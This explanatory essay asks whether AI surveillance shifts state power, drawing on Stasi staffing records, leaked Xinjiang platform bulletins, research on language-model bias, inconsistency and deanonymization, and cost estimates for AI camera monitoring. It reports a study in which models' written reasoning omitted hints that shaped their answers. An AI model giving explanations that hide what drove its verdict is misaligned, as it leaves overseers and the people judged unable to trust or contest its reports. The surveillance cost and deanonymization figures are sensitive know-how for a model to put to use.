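# Would AI that judges and acts against individuals under mass surveillance change the balance of power in a state?

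## What is the claim, and what has limited governments until now?

Mass surveillance is the collection of information about most or all of a country's people, whether or not the government suspects them of anything. Governments practised it long before computers, using informants, opened letters and card files, but they tended to gather more than their staff could read or act on. Several writers now argue that artificial intelligence (AI) removes this limit because software can read the material, pick out the people a ruler is looking for and take some of the action against them, so the ruler needs far fewer officials. They claim that this moves power away from everyone else and towards the system's controller, meaning the person or small group whose instructions it follows.

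### What it took to watch East Germany

The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, was East Germany's secret police and answered to the ruling communist party, the SED. On 31 October 1989, nine days before the Berlin Wall opened, it had 91,015 full-time employees, according to the historian Jens Gieseke in *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, a handbook from the Stasi archive. It also ran about 189,000 informants, 173,000 of them for its domestic security units, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, the archive's online document collection. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported that the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs had just raised the estimate of informants from 174,000. East Germany had 16 million people, so there was one full-time Stasi employee for every 176 inhabitants and one informant for every 85.

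An internal analysis of 1985, which Gieseke reprints, divides the full-time staff by activity. Some of the smaller categories appear together here.

| Activity | Share of staff (%) |
|---|---|
| Guard and security duties | 22.0 |
| Officers working on political cases | 15.0 |
| Supply and other support | 13.6 |
| Technical operations, including radio | 11.0 |
| Leadership | 8.9 |
| Typing | 6.7 |
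| Passport control and searches for wanted people | 5.6 |
| Other operational staff | 5.5 |
| Military operations | 5.0 |
| Medical care, personnel, training, other administration | 6.7 |

These categories do not separate watching from judging or acting, because the same case officer often did all three. They do show that much of the ministry existed to keep the rest running, since only about half of the staff had operational jobs, even in a wide sense. The officers on political cases, who came closest to judging individual citizens on the state's behalf, made up 15 percent of the staff, or roughly 12,800 people in 1985. The archive elsewhere gives a similar number, 12,000 to 13,000, for the officers who ran informants in the ministry's last years, though these were not necessarily the same people.

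Some of these people's work was simply watching. In hidden rooms at the country's 15 letter-sorting offices, Stasi employees in postal uniforms screened all letters against set criteria. The Museum für Kommunikation Frankfurt's diagram *Schaubild Postkontrolle* shows how staff pulled out letters to or from people under surveillance, opened them, resealed most of them and returned them to the post. From the 1970s the ministry used machines to open and close envelopes, but staff still had to judge which letters mattered.

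Governments have been limited by the work of judging the information they collect. A Stasi guideline of 1976 required officers to decide how to use each piece of information and which measures should follow, such as a check on one person or a full "operational case". Before settling on a plan, the Stasi made enquiries among the person's family, friends and colleagues. In the autumn of 1989, Main Department XX, the headquarters unit for churches, culture and political opposition, had 461 staff and just over 1,500 informants. It was working on 31 operational cases and 59 checks on individuals, or about one open file for every five full-time employees. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the staff had other duties and the district offices ran cases of their own. The same archive page also gives these files as a share of the headquarters total, which implies about 310 cases and 680 personal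 checks for the whole Berlin ministry. Few people received this kind of close attention, though a great many more appeared in the files in some way.

Acting against people also took labour. The Stasi could arrest someone, but where an arrest looked politically awkward it used *Zersetzung* ("decomposition"), in which officers might spread false rumours to wreck a person's confidence or reputation. Closing a case required a reasoned report that also set out any further steps, such as a travel ban. Gieseke mentions the shift to these laborious covert methods as one possible explanation for the ministry's rapid growth in the 1970s, but he does not consider the question settled.

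A fourth limit is the consent of the people who do the work. A state compels its citizens through police, soldiers, intelligence staff and officials, who all have to keep turning up and following orders. The Stasi worked hard to keep its staff loyal. It applied its standards of political loyalty to everyone from the kitchen help to the minister, and Gieseke's figures show that its personnel administration grew by 406 percent between 1968 and 1982, while the ministry as a whole grew by 123 percent. Erich Mielke, the minister from 1957 to 1989, told his personnel department in 1983 that a large staff was a security risk.

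The East German record is much better evidence that the three kinds of labour limited the government than that consent did. The Stasi grew continuously from the late 1950s, and fastest during the détente of the 1970s, when the country was under less outside threat. Gieseke finds that only the supply of people and money seems to have held it back, and only to a degree. In January 1983 Mielke ordered a freeze on staff numbers, citing the strained economy, smaller cohorts of young people and cuts to planned funds. Annual growth fell from about four percent to under two, but the total kept rising until 1987. There is no sign in these figures that the Stasi ran short of willing staff because people found the work repugnant.

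### The claim as an argument

Conventional software would have helped the Stasi much more with filing than with judging people. It follows hand-written rules, which are the categories, thresholds, forms and procedures that people must draw up before a bureaucracy or a computer can sort citizens. It is easy to write a rule that sets aside every letter to a Western broadcaster, but hard to write one that picks out letters by people who are losing faith in the party.

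Machine learning avoids this problem by using examples. To build a facial recognition system, engineers give a program a very large number of photographs, each labelled with the person's identity. The program adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers fit the labels, so nobody has to write down what makes a face recognisable. A language model is a machine-learning system that developers first train on enormous quantities of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word, and then train further to follow instructions. A user can type a request in ordinary language, attach a document and receive an answer. Developers can also connect the model to other software so that it can send messages, change records and start programs. The industry calls a model used in this way an agent.

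Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made the claim about rulers and their officials in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. The political scientist Rory Truex quotes the essay at length in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* The law professor Matthew Tokson had already argued much the same in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (2025). Truex also interviewed Jennifer Pan and Molly Roberts, two leading scholars of Chinese censorship, who doubt that the technology gives governments a lasting advantage over citizens.

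Set out in steps, the claim runs like this:

1. The state can obtain data on nearly everyone.
2. AI can judge each person from a plain instruction.
3. AI can also carry out the action that follows.
4. So fewer people need to cooperate.
5. Needing their cooperation was a check on the government.

Therefore power shifts to the controller.

Under the first premise, surveillance no longer depends on people posing as postal workers. Phones, payments and cameras now produce much of the record automatically, and Tokson cites estimates that China alone has more than half of the world's surveillance cameras. But this data doesn't necessarily reveal what people think, and people who know they are being watched may change what they say.

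The argument depends most on the premise about judging, because judging is what separates AI from better record-keeping. An open-ended judgement is a decision about a person that a model makes from a general instruction, with no rule written for the case. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, an essay that compares such systems with East Germany's human network, argues that AI can examine the content of communications and answer complicated questions about a person's movements and activities, which used to require human analysts. The argument requires these judgements to be good enough for the controller's purposes, though not fair, and whether they are good enough depends a good deal on error rates.

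The state can act against a person through administrative action or physical enforcement. Administrative action works through records and accounts, as when the state bans someone from travelling, cancels a visa or stops a payment. Software can do this wherever the records are digital and the system has permission to change them. Physical enforcement means arrest, detention or force applied to a person's body, and it requires a person or machine to be present. An argument that holds for administrative action may therefore not hold for physical enforcement.

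The fourth premise doesn't quite follow from the ones before it, because automation creates some jobs as it removes others. A surveillance system needs people to maintain it, supply it with data and electricity, and notice when it goes wrong. On the 1985 figures, software that did all the work of the officers on political cases would have replaced 15 percent of the Stasi's staff. But many of the guards, typists and suppliers were there because the ministry was so big, and a smaller ministry would have needed fewer of them. The total reduction in staff could therefore have been 15 percent or several times that.

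Premise five is about politics and depends on the idea of a check, which is anything that can stop or punish a government's use of power. Courts, legislatures and elections are formal checks, with powers laid down in law. Informal checks include protests, leaks and officials who refuse orders. The refusal check is the limit on a ruler that comes from needing many people to carry out orders, any of whom may refuse, stall or leak. In 2024, for example, South Korea's president sent soldiers into the National Assembly, and they did not fire on the unarmed people blocking their way. If such refusals are rare, or if rulers can easily replace those who refuse, the public loses less protection from automating the work than the argument implies.

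Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion also depends on no other check growing enough to make up for the one that shrinks. Advocates of the conclusion do not always state this assumption. A country could automate its police and strengthen its courts in the same year, though this does not mean that any country would.

### Cheaper repression, or repression without consent

The claim has two versions, which people often mix up. In the weak version, AI lets a government watch and punish as many people as before with less money and fewer staff, or more people for the same money, but the government still depends on its remaining staff. In the strong version, whoever controls the AI no longer needs anyone's consent.

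Tokson's article contains both forms of the claim. He expects automated policing to need far fewer officers than traditional policing, and he says that at the extreme a single person commanding an automated force could dominate an area with no human allies. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports Amodei's fear that, with autonomous weapons, too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. This is close to the strong form, but those few people would still have to agree with one another.

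The two forms differ greatly. If the Stasi had cut nine tenths of its staff, it would still have had about 9,100 employees, and the party would still have had to recruit them, pay them and worry about their loyalty, although 9,100 people are easier to select and reward than 91,000. Evidence that software does the work of many analysts therefore supports the weak form but has little bearing on the strong one, which requires machines to take over physical enforcement and their own upkeep too.

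### Power between whom?

"Balance of power" can mean at least four relations here, and AI might push them in different directions.

The balance of power that most people have in mind is between ruler and citizens. It depends on how easily the state can find and punish its opponents, and how easily they can organise against it. A huge security apparatus does not settle this by itself. According to the foreword of *Stasi raus es ist aus*, a document collection from the Stasi archive (BStU), the Stasi had made East Germans feel that it was everywhere. Yet in the weeks after the government renamed the Stasi in November 1989, citizens' committees occupied its offices and secured the files.

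A ruler also has to manage his own officials. The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting subordinates with their own interests to do what their superior wants, and of finding out what they are doing. Erich Honecker, who led the SED from 1971, later said that Mielke had told him the ministry had 35,000 employees. Gieseke finds this hard to believe, but he also documents that when the head of the State Planning Commission asked for the ministry's staffing and payroll totals in February 1989, Mielke intervened and two senior party secretaries declared the request void. In a chapter of Münkel's *Staatssicherheit* (2015), a reader on the secret police, the historian Helge Heidemeyer writes that party leaders complained in 1962 that the Stasi was overstepping its powers, and that the ministry changed little in response. He still concludes that it remained an eager servant of the party.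 If AI replaced such officials, a ruler would gain even if none of them had ever thought of refusing an order.

Relations between the executive and the courts or legislature are a separate question. The party's complaints of 1962 included arrests without a judge's warrant and house searches without a prosecutor's order. The National Defence Council was supposed to supervise the country's armed bodies, but it discussed Stasi business only twelve times in almost thirty years, and mostly matters such as promotions. In a state like that, there would be few formal checks left for AI to weaken, while a democracy has more to lose but also more means of resisting.

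Finally, a ruler who replaces officials with a company's AI model depends less on the officials but more on the company. This issue hardly arose in East Germany. The postal ministry depended on the SED, so the Stasi needed no company's agreement to read the mail. Today private companies build many of the most capable AI models. According to The Decoder, Anthropic held a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense while Amodei was calling AI-powered mass surveillance of a democracy's own population entirely illegitimate.

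## How can AI judge people without rules written in advance?

Anyone who wants software to sort a population has to tell it whom to look for. Officials can write rules, train a classifier to find what past cases have in common, or describe the target to a language model in ordinary language. These methods differ in how much work people must do beforehand and in what they leave for a court or a journalist to examine.

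| | Hand-written rules | Trained classifier | Language model with an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prepare | A list of criteria, with a measure for each | Many past cases, each labelled with the "right" answer | A sentence or a page of text |
| What goes in | Fields in a record, such as calls abroad | The kind of data the training cases contained | Letters, messages, reports, whole files |
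| What comes out | A match or no match | A score | A verdict in words, often with reasons |
| Record that remains | The rule and the fact that met it | The score, the parameters and the training cases | The instruction, the file and the answer, if someone keeps them |
| To change the target | Rewrite the criteria | Collect new labels and retrain | Rewrite the sentence |

### Hand-written rules in Xinjiang

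Xinjiang, in north-western China, is home to 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Its police run the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which gathers data about residents and sends officials the names of people it flags as suspicious. Outsiders know an unusual amount about the platform. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six state and commercial systems from six countries in *From Democracies to Autocracies*. They had more technical detail on the Xinjiang platform than on an American company's licence-plate reader, according to Bernard (2026) in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*.

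Much of that knowledge comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organisation obtained a copy of the phone app that officials use to communicate with the platform, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered it. They had no password and never connected to the servers, so they could read the app's questions and menus but saw no real person's data. They learned little about how the central system worked.

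Somebody had to decide what counted as suspicious before the platform could flag anyone. The app contains a list of 36 "person types" for special attention. Some are religious, such as unofficial imams and people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". Others have no obvious link to religion or violence: people who have stopped using a smartphone, who rarely use their front door, whose household uses an abnormal amount of electricity, or who decline to take part in activities the local government organises. The last type is "Other". A separate list names 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp.

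The platform then needs data it can compare with the criteria. Officials enter details such as a person's height and blood type, while checkpoints, cameras and electricity meters supply much of the rest. The system links all this to the person's national identity number. Drivers must swipe their identity cards at petrol stations, for instance, so the system can check whether the person buying the fuel is the car's registered owner. If not, it alerts an official to investigate. Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the platform appeared to work this way, using simple statements of the form "if a, then b".

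After an alert, an official asks questions and fills in a form. If the alert is for high electricity use, the official can choose from explanations that include new appliances, renovation and being a farmer, and must also say whether the police should look into it further.

Two leaked bulletins from June 2017 show what such rules produced. In the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017), the regional security leadership counted at least 4,122 people who had used the same identity card to open and close an account at least three times. Anyone who understood the rule could reproduce that list from the same records. The Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), issued four days later, reports that the platform flagged 24,412 people in four southern prefectures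 from 19 to 25 June, and that local officials reported what they had done about them.

| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64.2 |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 22.6 |
| Put under preventative surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6 |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 2.9 |
| No outcome given | 419 | 1.7 |

"Education and training" meant the internment camps. The last row is the total minus the other rows. The prefectures' totals add up to 24,612, which doesn't match the stated total, so the document or its English translation contains an error. The Irish Times' *China Cables*, which reported on the leak, gives the same total and the same four outcomes. *About the China Cables Investigation*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), also gives 15,683. ICIJ reported that the Chinese government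 called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news".

If the figures are genuine, officials checked and cleared at most the 419 people the bulletin leaves unexplained, since it has no row for cleared people. The 5,508 may include many people officials could not find, because the bulletin reports problems with people who had moved away, unregistered phones and dead people's documents still in use.

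Some criteria were too broad to act on alone. According to The Irish Times, another bulletin put the number of Uyghur users of one file-sharing app, Zapya, at 1,869,100. Zhu Hailun, the security official who issued it, then picked out users who were also suspect for another reason, such as ties to unauthorised imams.

### Where the rules ran out

The platform's rules produced a list of names, but people decided what to do about each one. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command told prefectures to choose a measure according to the "weights" of a person's labels, with several labels justifying a harsher measure. Officials' written records were often much vaguer than that.

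Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analysed a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. It lists each person's date of detention, the batch in which the big data program flagged them and a reason, usually in a sentence or two. One woman, "Ms. T", was detained for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, timed to the second. Human Rights Watch called the number and reached her sister. A rule leaves a record like this, and a court willing to hear the case could have asked who was calling and why it mattered. But Human Rights Watch found no sign that prosecutors or judges took part in the detentions.

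Other entries in the same spreadsheet give no such fact. Officials detained people for being "generally untrustworthy", for "unstable thoughts", or for belonging to an untrustworthy younger generation. They sent one man to a camp because suspicion of him "cannot be eliminated". Apart from age, these reasons would be hard to turn into conditions that a conventional program could check.

This second stage of judgement took a lot of labour, and it was also where the system went wrong from the government's point of view. An official told Human Rights Watch that once arrest quotas arrived, officials picked up drunkards, lazy people and people who argued in the neighbourhood, and accused them of extremism. Later, they cleared people with little checking. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had just been working in the fields, wait for a yes and record that everything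 was fine. The official said that there were too many checks to do seriously and that everyone wanted to leave.

In the parts of the Xinjiang platform that Human Rights Watch could see, AI was mostly used to recognise things. The platform's app, for example, used facial recognition from a Chinese company, Face++, to compare a person with an identity photograph. Most of the available evidence suggests that rules and officials decided who was a threat. Researchers often describe the platform as an AI system, and *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, describes predictive analytics that flag "risky" people from patterns of behaviour. That may be true of parts that Human Rights Watch could not see.

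### Learning from past cases

Suppose the authorities had wanted a program, rather than officials, to predict who was untrustworthy. To build a classifier, they would first collect the records of people whom officials had already assessed and label each one with the verdict. Engineers would train the program on these cases until its answers largely matched the labels, so nobody would have to explain what makes a person untrustworthy. The program would then score every other resident, and someone would choose a decision threshold, the score above which the system treats a person as a target.

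The difficulty is that a label such as "untrustworthy" only records an official's opinion, whereas a name on a photograph has a right answer. A classifier trained on Xinjiang's detentions would have learned partly to find drunkards, because officials had labelled drunkards as extremists to meet quotas. It would also have learned from the villagers whom tired officials had cleared with little scrutiny. Its score might look more objective than the officials' opinions while repeating their errors.

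New targets are also a problem, because a classifier has no past cases to learn from for a group such as a protest movement that began last week or a category the ruler has just thought of. Somebody has to find and label enough members of the group before the classifier can look for more, and by then the group may have changed its habits.

A classifier's decision is also hard to challenge, because the parameters that turn data into a score seldom amount to a reason that a person could answer. Barez and colleagues argue that this opacity deprives courts and legislators of the knowledge they need to contest a decision. They cite secret risk scoring in democracies, including a Dutch model for welfare fraud and an American programme that scored air travellers, and write that legislators learned of the systems only after leaks. Secrecy is a separate problem from opacity, though, because a government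 can also keep a simple rule secret.

### A plain instruction

With a language model, an official writes down what to look for, perhaps people who are losing faith in the government. For each person, software passes the state's material to the model, which returns a verdict and a written explanation. The official doesn't need a list of 36 types or a stock of labelled cases, because the model has learned how people ordinarily express loyalty, doubt, boredom and sarcasm from the vast amount of human writing in its training text.

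Judging people without rules written in advance makes it easy to change who is targeted. In Xinjiang, "Operation 913" appears to have been a crackdown on people with forbidden content or software on their phones, and the surveillance app had a separate alert page and feedback form for it. Someone using a language model might only need to add one sentence to its instructions. They could also apply that sentence to old records. Officials in Aksu, Xinjiang, detained one man for studying the Quran in the mid-1980s and letting his wife wear a veil in the early 2000s, but they could only use past conduct that someone had noted or remembered. A state that stores people's messages could have software reread all of them whenever its idea of an enemy changed.

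Software can now also work with vague aims, as people always could and as the Aksu reasons show. In a bulletin reported by The Irish Times, Zhu ordered the arrest of certain people at the border if "suspected terrorism cannot be ruled out", which is a very open standard. A language model could apply such a standard to everyone without large numbers of tired officials making visits. From 2014, Xinjiang sent out 200,000 officials to visit and watch residents, and if the official's account is typical, the answers on the forms were still often made up.

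People judged by AI without written rules may have no rule to contest. Xinjiang differs less in this respect than it seems to, because the authorities there kept many of their criteria from the public. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Nurmuhemmet said that people didn't know which apps or websites counted as unlawful. Alim, a former detainee, set off an alarm when he entered a shopping mall. The police told him that they updated the list every day and that he had better stay at home.

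People can infer secret rules from their effects. When neighbours disappear after the police find WhatsApp on their phones, others can work out that they should delete it. An open-ended search for disloyalty gives them much less evidence of what to avoid. A model that reads a person's whole file could also treat deleting the app as suspicious, although hand-written rules can penalise avoidance too, since people who gave up their smartphones were among the 36 types.

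### Why it matters whether there is a rule

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave a classic account of what people lose when a government has no rules. He imagines a king called Rex who wants to reform his country's law and fails in eight ways. Rex first tries to write a code, finds he is no good at generalising, and decides to judge each dispute as it comes. His subjects can find no pattern in the judgements. He later writes a code but keeps it secret.

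Fuller turns the failures into eight requirements. A government must have general rules, publish them, and apply them only to future conduct. The rules must be understandable, must not contradict one another or demand the impossible, and must not change too often. Officials must also follow them. His reason is that law is a kind of bargain. The government tells citizens what it expects of them and assures them that, if they comply, it will judge them only by those expectations; without that assurance, they would gain nothing by obeying.

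Xinjiang's system already broke most of this bargain. Its criteria were secret, they reached back decades, and officials under quotas ignored them. But it had general criteria of a sort, so we can at least say what the government was punishing. Open-ended judgement repeats Rex's first failure, which was to decide each case without a rule. Publishing the instruction would not help much. A law consisting only of the words "the disloyal shall not travel" would be general, public and stable, but nobody could tell from it how to stay out of trouble.

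One good objection to relying too heavily on Fuller here is that ordinary law is full of vague standards, such as "reasonable care", which most people regard as legitimate. Courts make these standards workable by giving reasons in public and treating earlier decisions as a guide to later ones. Vagueness is tolerable when an institution gradually makes it predictable, but no institution does this for a secret model in a security service. Another good objection, made by the British philosopher H. L. A. Hart, is that a government could satisfy all of Fuller's requirements and still do great evil. China could publish the 36 types, apply them consistently and still intern people for collecting money for a mosque. Even so, published rules let people know how to avoid punishment, and they let outsiders show that the government has broken them.

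James Scott, an American political scientist and anthropologist, argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that states rely on categories because a central government can't deal with a society in all its local variety. To make the society "legible", the government gives people permanent surnames, maps who owns which field and replaces local measures with standard ones. Each of these leaves out most of the detail. In one of Scott's main examples, German foresters came to see woodland as a quantity of timber and planted it accordingly. The simplified forests later did badly because the omitted detail had mattered.

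The 36 types are an example of this kind of simplification. An official in the regional capital cannot know villagers personally, but can count how many have stopped using a smartphone. These crude categories harm people who fit them by accident, but they also protect some people who fit none of them, such as a man who despises the government but uses a normal amount of electricity and greets his neighbours.

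A language model weakens that protection because it can read the letters themselves, so the state no longer has to reduce a person to a few fields before judging them. This greatly changes the first half of Scott's account, in which a state could see people from a distance only by simplifying them. The second half mostly still holds, because the verdict must still end in one of a few measures, such as a camp place or a travel ban, and the file is still only a partial record of a life. The file holds what people wrote when they suspected that someone was reading, so a great deal of it can be pretence. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) uses Scott to argue that the more a regime acts on its measurements of loyalty, the more citizens learn to avoid the signals and officials learn to adjust the numbers.

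### How well do language models judge people?

All of this assumes that the model's verdicts depend on the person in the file. If they vary at random, or depend mainly on how someone writes, the controller's choice of whom to act against is closer to random.

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested whether models give the same answer when asked the same legal question several times. It used 500 hard questions from real court cases, each with two parties and arguments on both sides, and the setting that should make answers most repeatable. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 all sometimes decided for different parties on the same question. Developers have since replaced all three, so the result is a poor guide to how often today's models would change their answers. The questions were also deliberately difficult. But a judgement matters most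 to people whose cases are close, and for them a second run of the same file could change the outcome.

A controller could hide this inconsistency by running each file once, or reduce it by running the file many times and taking the majority verdict, but neither would show that the verdict was right. Human officials are inconsistent too. *The Karakax List* describes a second leaked file from Xinjiang, which contains 665 rows about only 311 interned people, and the rows for one person differ mainly in the final verdict. But a thousand officials will make different mistakes, while a single model that misinterprets a dialect or a style of prayer will make the same mistake about everyone who shares it.

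There is evidence that models make such mistakes. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect*, gave models short texts in either African American English or standard American English, without mentioning anyone's race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, and were more likely to convict them and sentence them to death in hypothetical trials. An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had several models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned sex and race. The models tended to score women higher than similarly qualified men, and Black men lower. These differences could change a candidate's chance of getting the job by about one to three percentage points.

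Those percentages are small compared with the effect the Xinjiang authorities produced on purpose. A ruler who wants to single out a minority may not mind or even notice that a model is biased against it. The bias matters more to a ruler who wants to find the few members who are organising against him, because the model may be reacting to how the whole minority writes.

The reasons a model gives can also omit what led to its verdict, which is a particular problem for anyone trying to contest it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answer into test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. So a file may contain a fluent explanation of why someone is disloyal that leaves out what actually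 led to the verdict. A hand-written rule doesn't have this defect, because the fact in the record is what triggered the alert.

Models look much stronger at working out which pieces of data belong to the same person. The Xinjiang platform joined records by identity number, and it ran into trouble when people used someone else's card. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) studied cases without such a number. They used language models to link accounts on different websites, or different parts of one person's posting history, from the content of the writing. When they tuned the system so that nine in ten of its proposed matches were correct, it found up to 68 percent of the true matches. The best method without a language model found almost none.

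The researchers' subjects may have been easier to identify than a careful dissident, because some had openly linked their own accounts, which is how the researchers knew the correct matches. Even so, this is the most worrying of these results for someone who writes under a false name. A match between two accounts is either right or wrong, so a controller can measure the model's accuracy and improve it. None of these experiments tested whether a model can detect political disloyalty, and it isn't clear how researchers would determine the correct answers.

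### Do the rules come back?

Anastasopoulos and Lian give reasons to doubt that a good enough language model would let a state do without written rules. They argue that AI "bureaucratizes uncertainty", meaning that the hard choices move into models, thresholds, filings and security reviews, where officials still have to make them. They call one of these choices, between flagging too many innocent people and missing too many opponents, the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

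China's algorithm registry is one of their examples. Since March 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has required major platforms to file details of any recommendation system that could affect public opinion or "social mobilization". The companies must also assess these systems themselves and update the filings when the systems change. In August 2022 the regulator made public a first batch of filings, from firms including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Similar rules on synthetic media and generative AI add identity checks and human review of politically sensitive functions. The spread of AI has given the Chinese state new administrative work.

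The same thing could happen inside a surveillance system. The first instruction might be a single sentence. The system would then flag many people nobody wanted flagged, and someone would add an exception for them, much as the Xinjiang app has a menu entry for farmers with large electricity bills. After a year of exceptions, the instruction could be as long as a manual. Before each change, a cautious ministry would want to test the new wording on cases whose answers it had already agreed, which means labelling people again. It would also want logs, because a ruler who can't check what the system did can't rely on it any more than on the officials it replaced.

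Most of these rules would probably return in any system that a government used for long, but as rules for operating the machine. Fuller distinguished law from what he called managerial direction, in which a superior tells subordinates how to serve the superior's purposes. A manager has practical reasons to be clear and consistent, but makes no promise to the people being directed. An instruction to a language model is direction of this kind. The controller can change it in an afternoon without telling anyone, and a citizen who obtained it still could not predict the model's decisions with much confidence.

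The registry does not fill that gap, because companies file its entries about systems that recommend things to users, and the filings help the regulator supervise those companies. A Uyghur who sets off an alarm at a checkpoint can't look up the reason in the registry. People can at least challenge a rule they know, as Australians eventually challenged the arithmetic behind Robodebt, a scheme that automatically claimed back welfare payments.

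Written instructions and logs can still be useful to people outside the system because they can leak. The 36 types are publicly known because Human Rights Watch obtained the app. A leaked instruction would be easier to understand than the app's source code, and a plain-language order to find "the disloyal" would be hard to explain away. A controller could avoid that risk by keeping no records, but would then have little way to check what the machine had done.

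## How cheaply and how accurately can AI screen a whole population?

When a controller uses a language model instead of human readers, the price of running the model determines how much of a population the controller can afford to screen, and the model's error rate determines how useful the resulting list of names is.

### The price of watching every camera

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (March 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel worked out what it would cost for AI to look through the footage from every surveillance camera in the United States. He argues that some forms of mass surveillance are already legal there, and that the government has held back mainly because it doesn't employ enough people to go through the material.

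He assumes that the country has 100 million cameras and that processing images with a fairly good open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, costs ten cents per million tokens. A token is the unit companies use to charge for a model's input and output, usually a fragment of a word or a small piece of a picture. He counts one frame from each camera every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens per frame.

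At that rate, a camera produces 8,640 frames a day, or about 3.15 million a year. A year of frames comes to 3.15 billion tokens and costs about $315 to process, which would pay a guard earning $20 an hour for about two eight-hour days. Processing the frames from all 100 million cameras would cost $31.5 billion a year.

The American camera bill would be about 16 percent of China's estimated spending on public security in 2019, so a large state that cared enough could pay it today. A Taiwanese defence institute put that spending, which Chinese officials call "stability maintenance", at 1,331.7 billion yuan ($198.5 billion), more than China's official military budget. The Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law (2026) cites the estimate in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, and adds that nobody knows whether AI has made stability maintenance cheaper overall, since China still employs many people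 to check what the software finds.

Dwarkesh Patel assumes that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold every year, so using AI to monitor the cameras would cost about $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two. He suggests that by 2030, watching the whole country might cost less than remodelling the White House.

### How fast are prices falling?

Studies of AI prices disagree widely. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match an older model's score on each of six standard tests, or benchmarks. The price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. For GPT-4's level on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell by a factor of 40 a year. According to Epoch AI's later summary, these falls took place between April 2023 and March 2025. Epoch AI cautioned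 that the steepest falls were recent and might not last.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also held performance fixed, using a larger set of prices, and found that the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Patel's assumption is at the upper end of this range.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) matched 21,024 posted prices to a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. It found that the price of a token at constant capability fell by about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 10 to 59 percent a year, but even the top of that range is far below a tenfold fall. Prices fell in steps as new models arrived. Half of the decline came in two months, and the index didn't fall between January and July 2026. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports a similar decline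 for cheap models, whose prices halve every 1.10 years, but almost no trend in the prices of the most capable models.

Here is what each rate would do to the $31.5 billion bill in two years.

| Assumed fall in price | Price per million tokens after two years | Yearly bill for all cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times a year | $0.00004 | $12.6 million |
| 10 times a year | $0.001 | $315 million |
| 5 times a year | $0.004 | $1.26 billion |
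| Half every 1.10 years | $0.028 | $8.9 billion |
| 40 percent a year | $0.036 | $11.4 billion |

The studies disagree partly because Epoch AI tracked only the cheapest model that reached a given score, while Zhu estimated the price of capability across all models on sale, including expensive ones. That doesn't explain the whole gap, because the cheapest models in Zhu's data also fell in price more slowly than the earlier studies would suggest. The studies also cover different years, and the decline in prices may have slowed.

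The very large figures also combine several causes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that better algorithms alone cut costs by a factor of about 3.2 a year, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5 to 6.8. Some of the remaining fall comes from cheaper hardware, changes in what companies charge, and developers spending much more on training a small model so that it costs less to run. At that rate, better algorithms alone would bring the camera bill down to about $3 billion in two years.

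For watching cameras, the relevant price is that of the cheapest adequate model, because noting that a man has left a building doesn't require the best one. This is a reason to prefer the approaches of Epoch AI and of Gundlach and colleagues. But their studies used tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and conversation, so they don't measure the price of reading camera footage.

Patel's starting price is also already near the lowest on the market. Epoch AI's table of models that set price records includes one that cost ten cents per million tokens in July 2024 and another that cost seven cents that October. It lists nothing cheaper through February 2025, when it ends. In most of the dramatic price falls, an ability that once cost $10 or $40 per million tokens became available for about ten cents. Those falls don't show that a million tokens will ever sell for a tenth of a cent, the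 price needed for a $315 million bill. That bill looks optimistic for 2028, and $12.6 million looks far-fetched.

A controller could also lower the bill without waiting for prices to fall. Taking one frame a minute instead of six would cut it to $5.3 billion at today's prices, and skipping frames in which nothing has moved would cut it further.

### What the estimate leaves out

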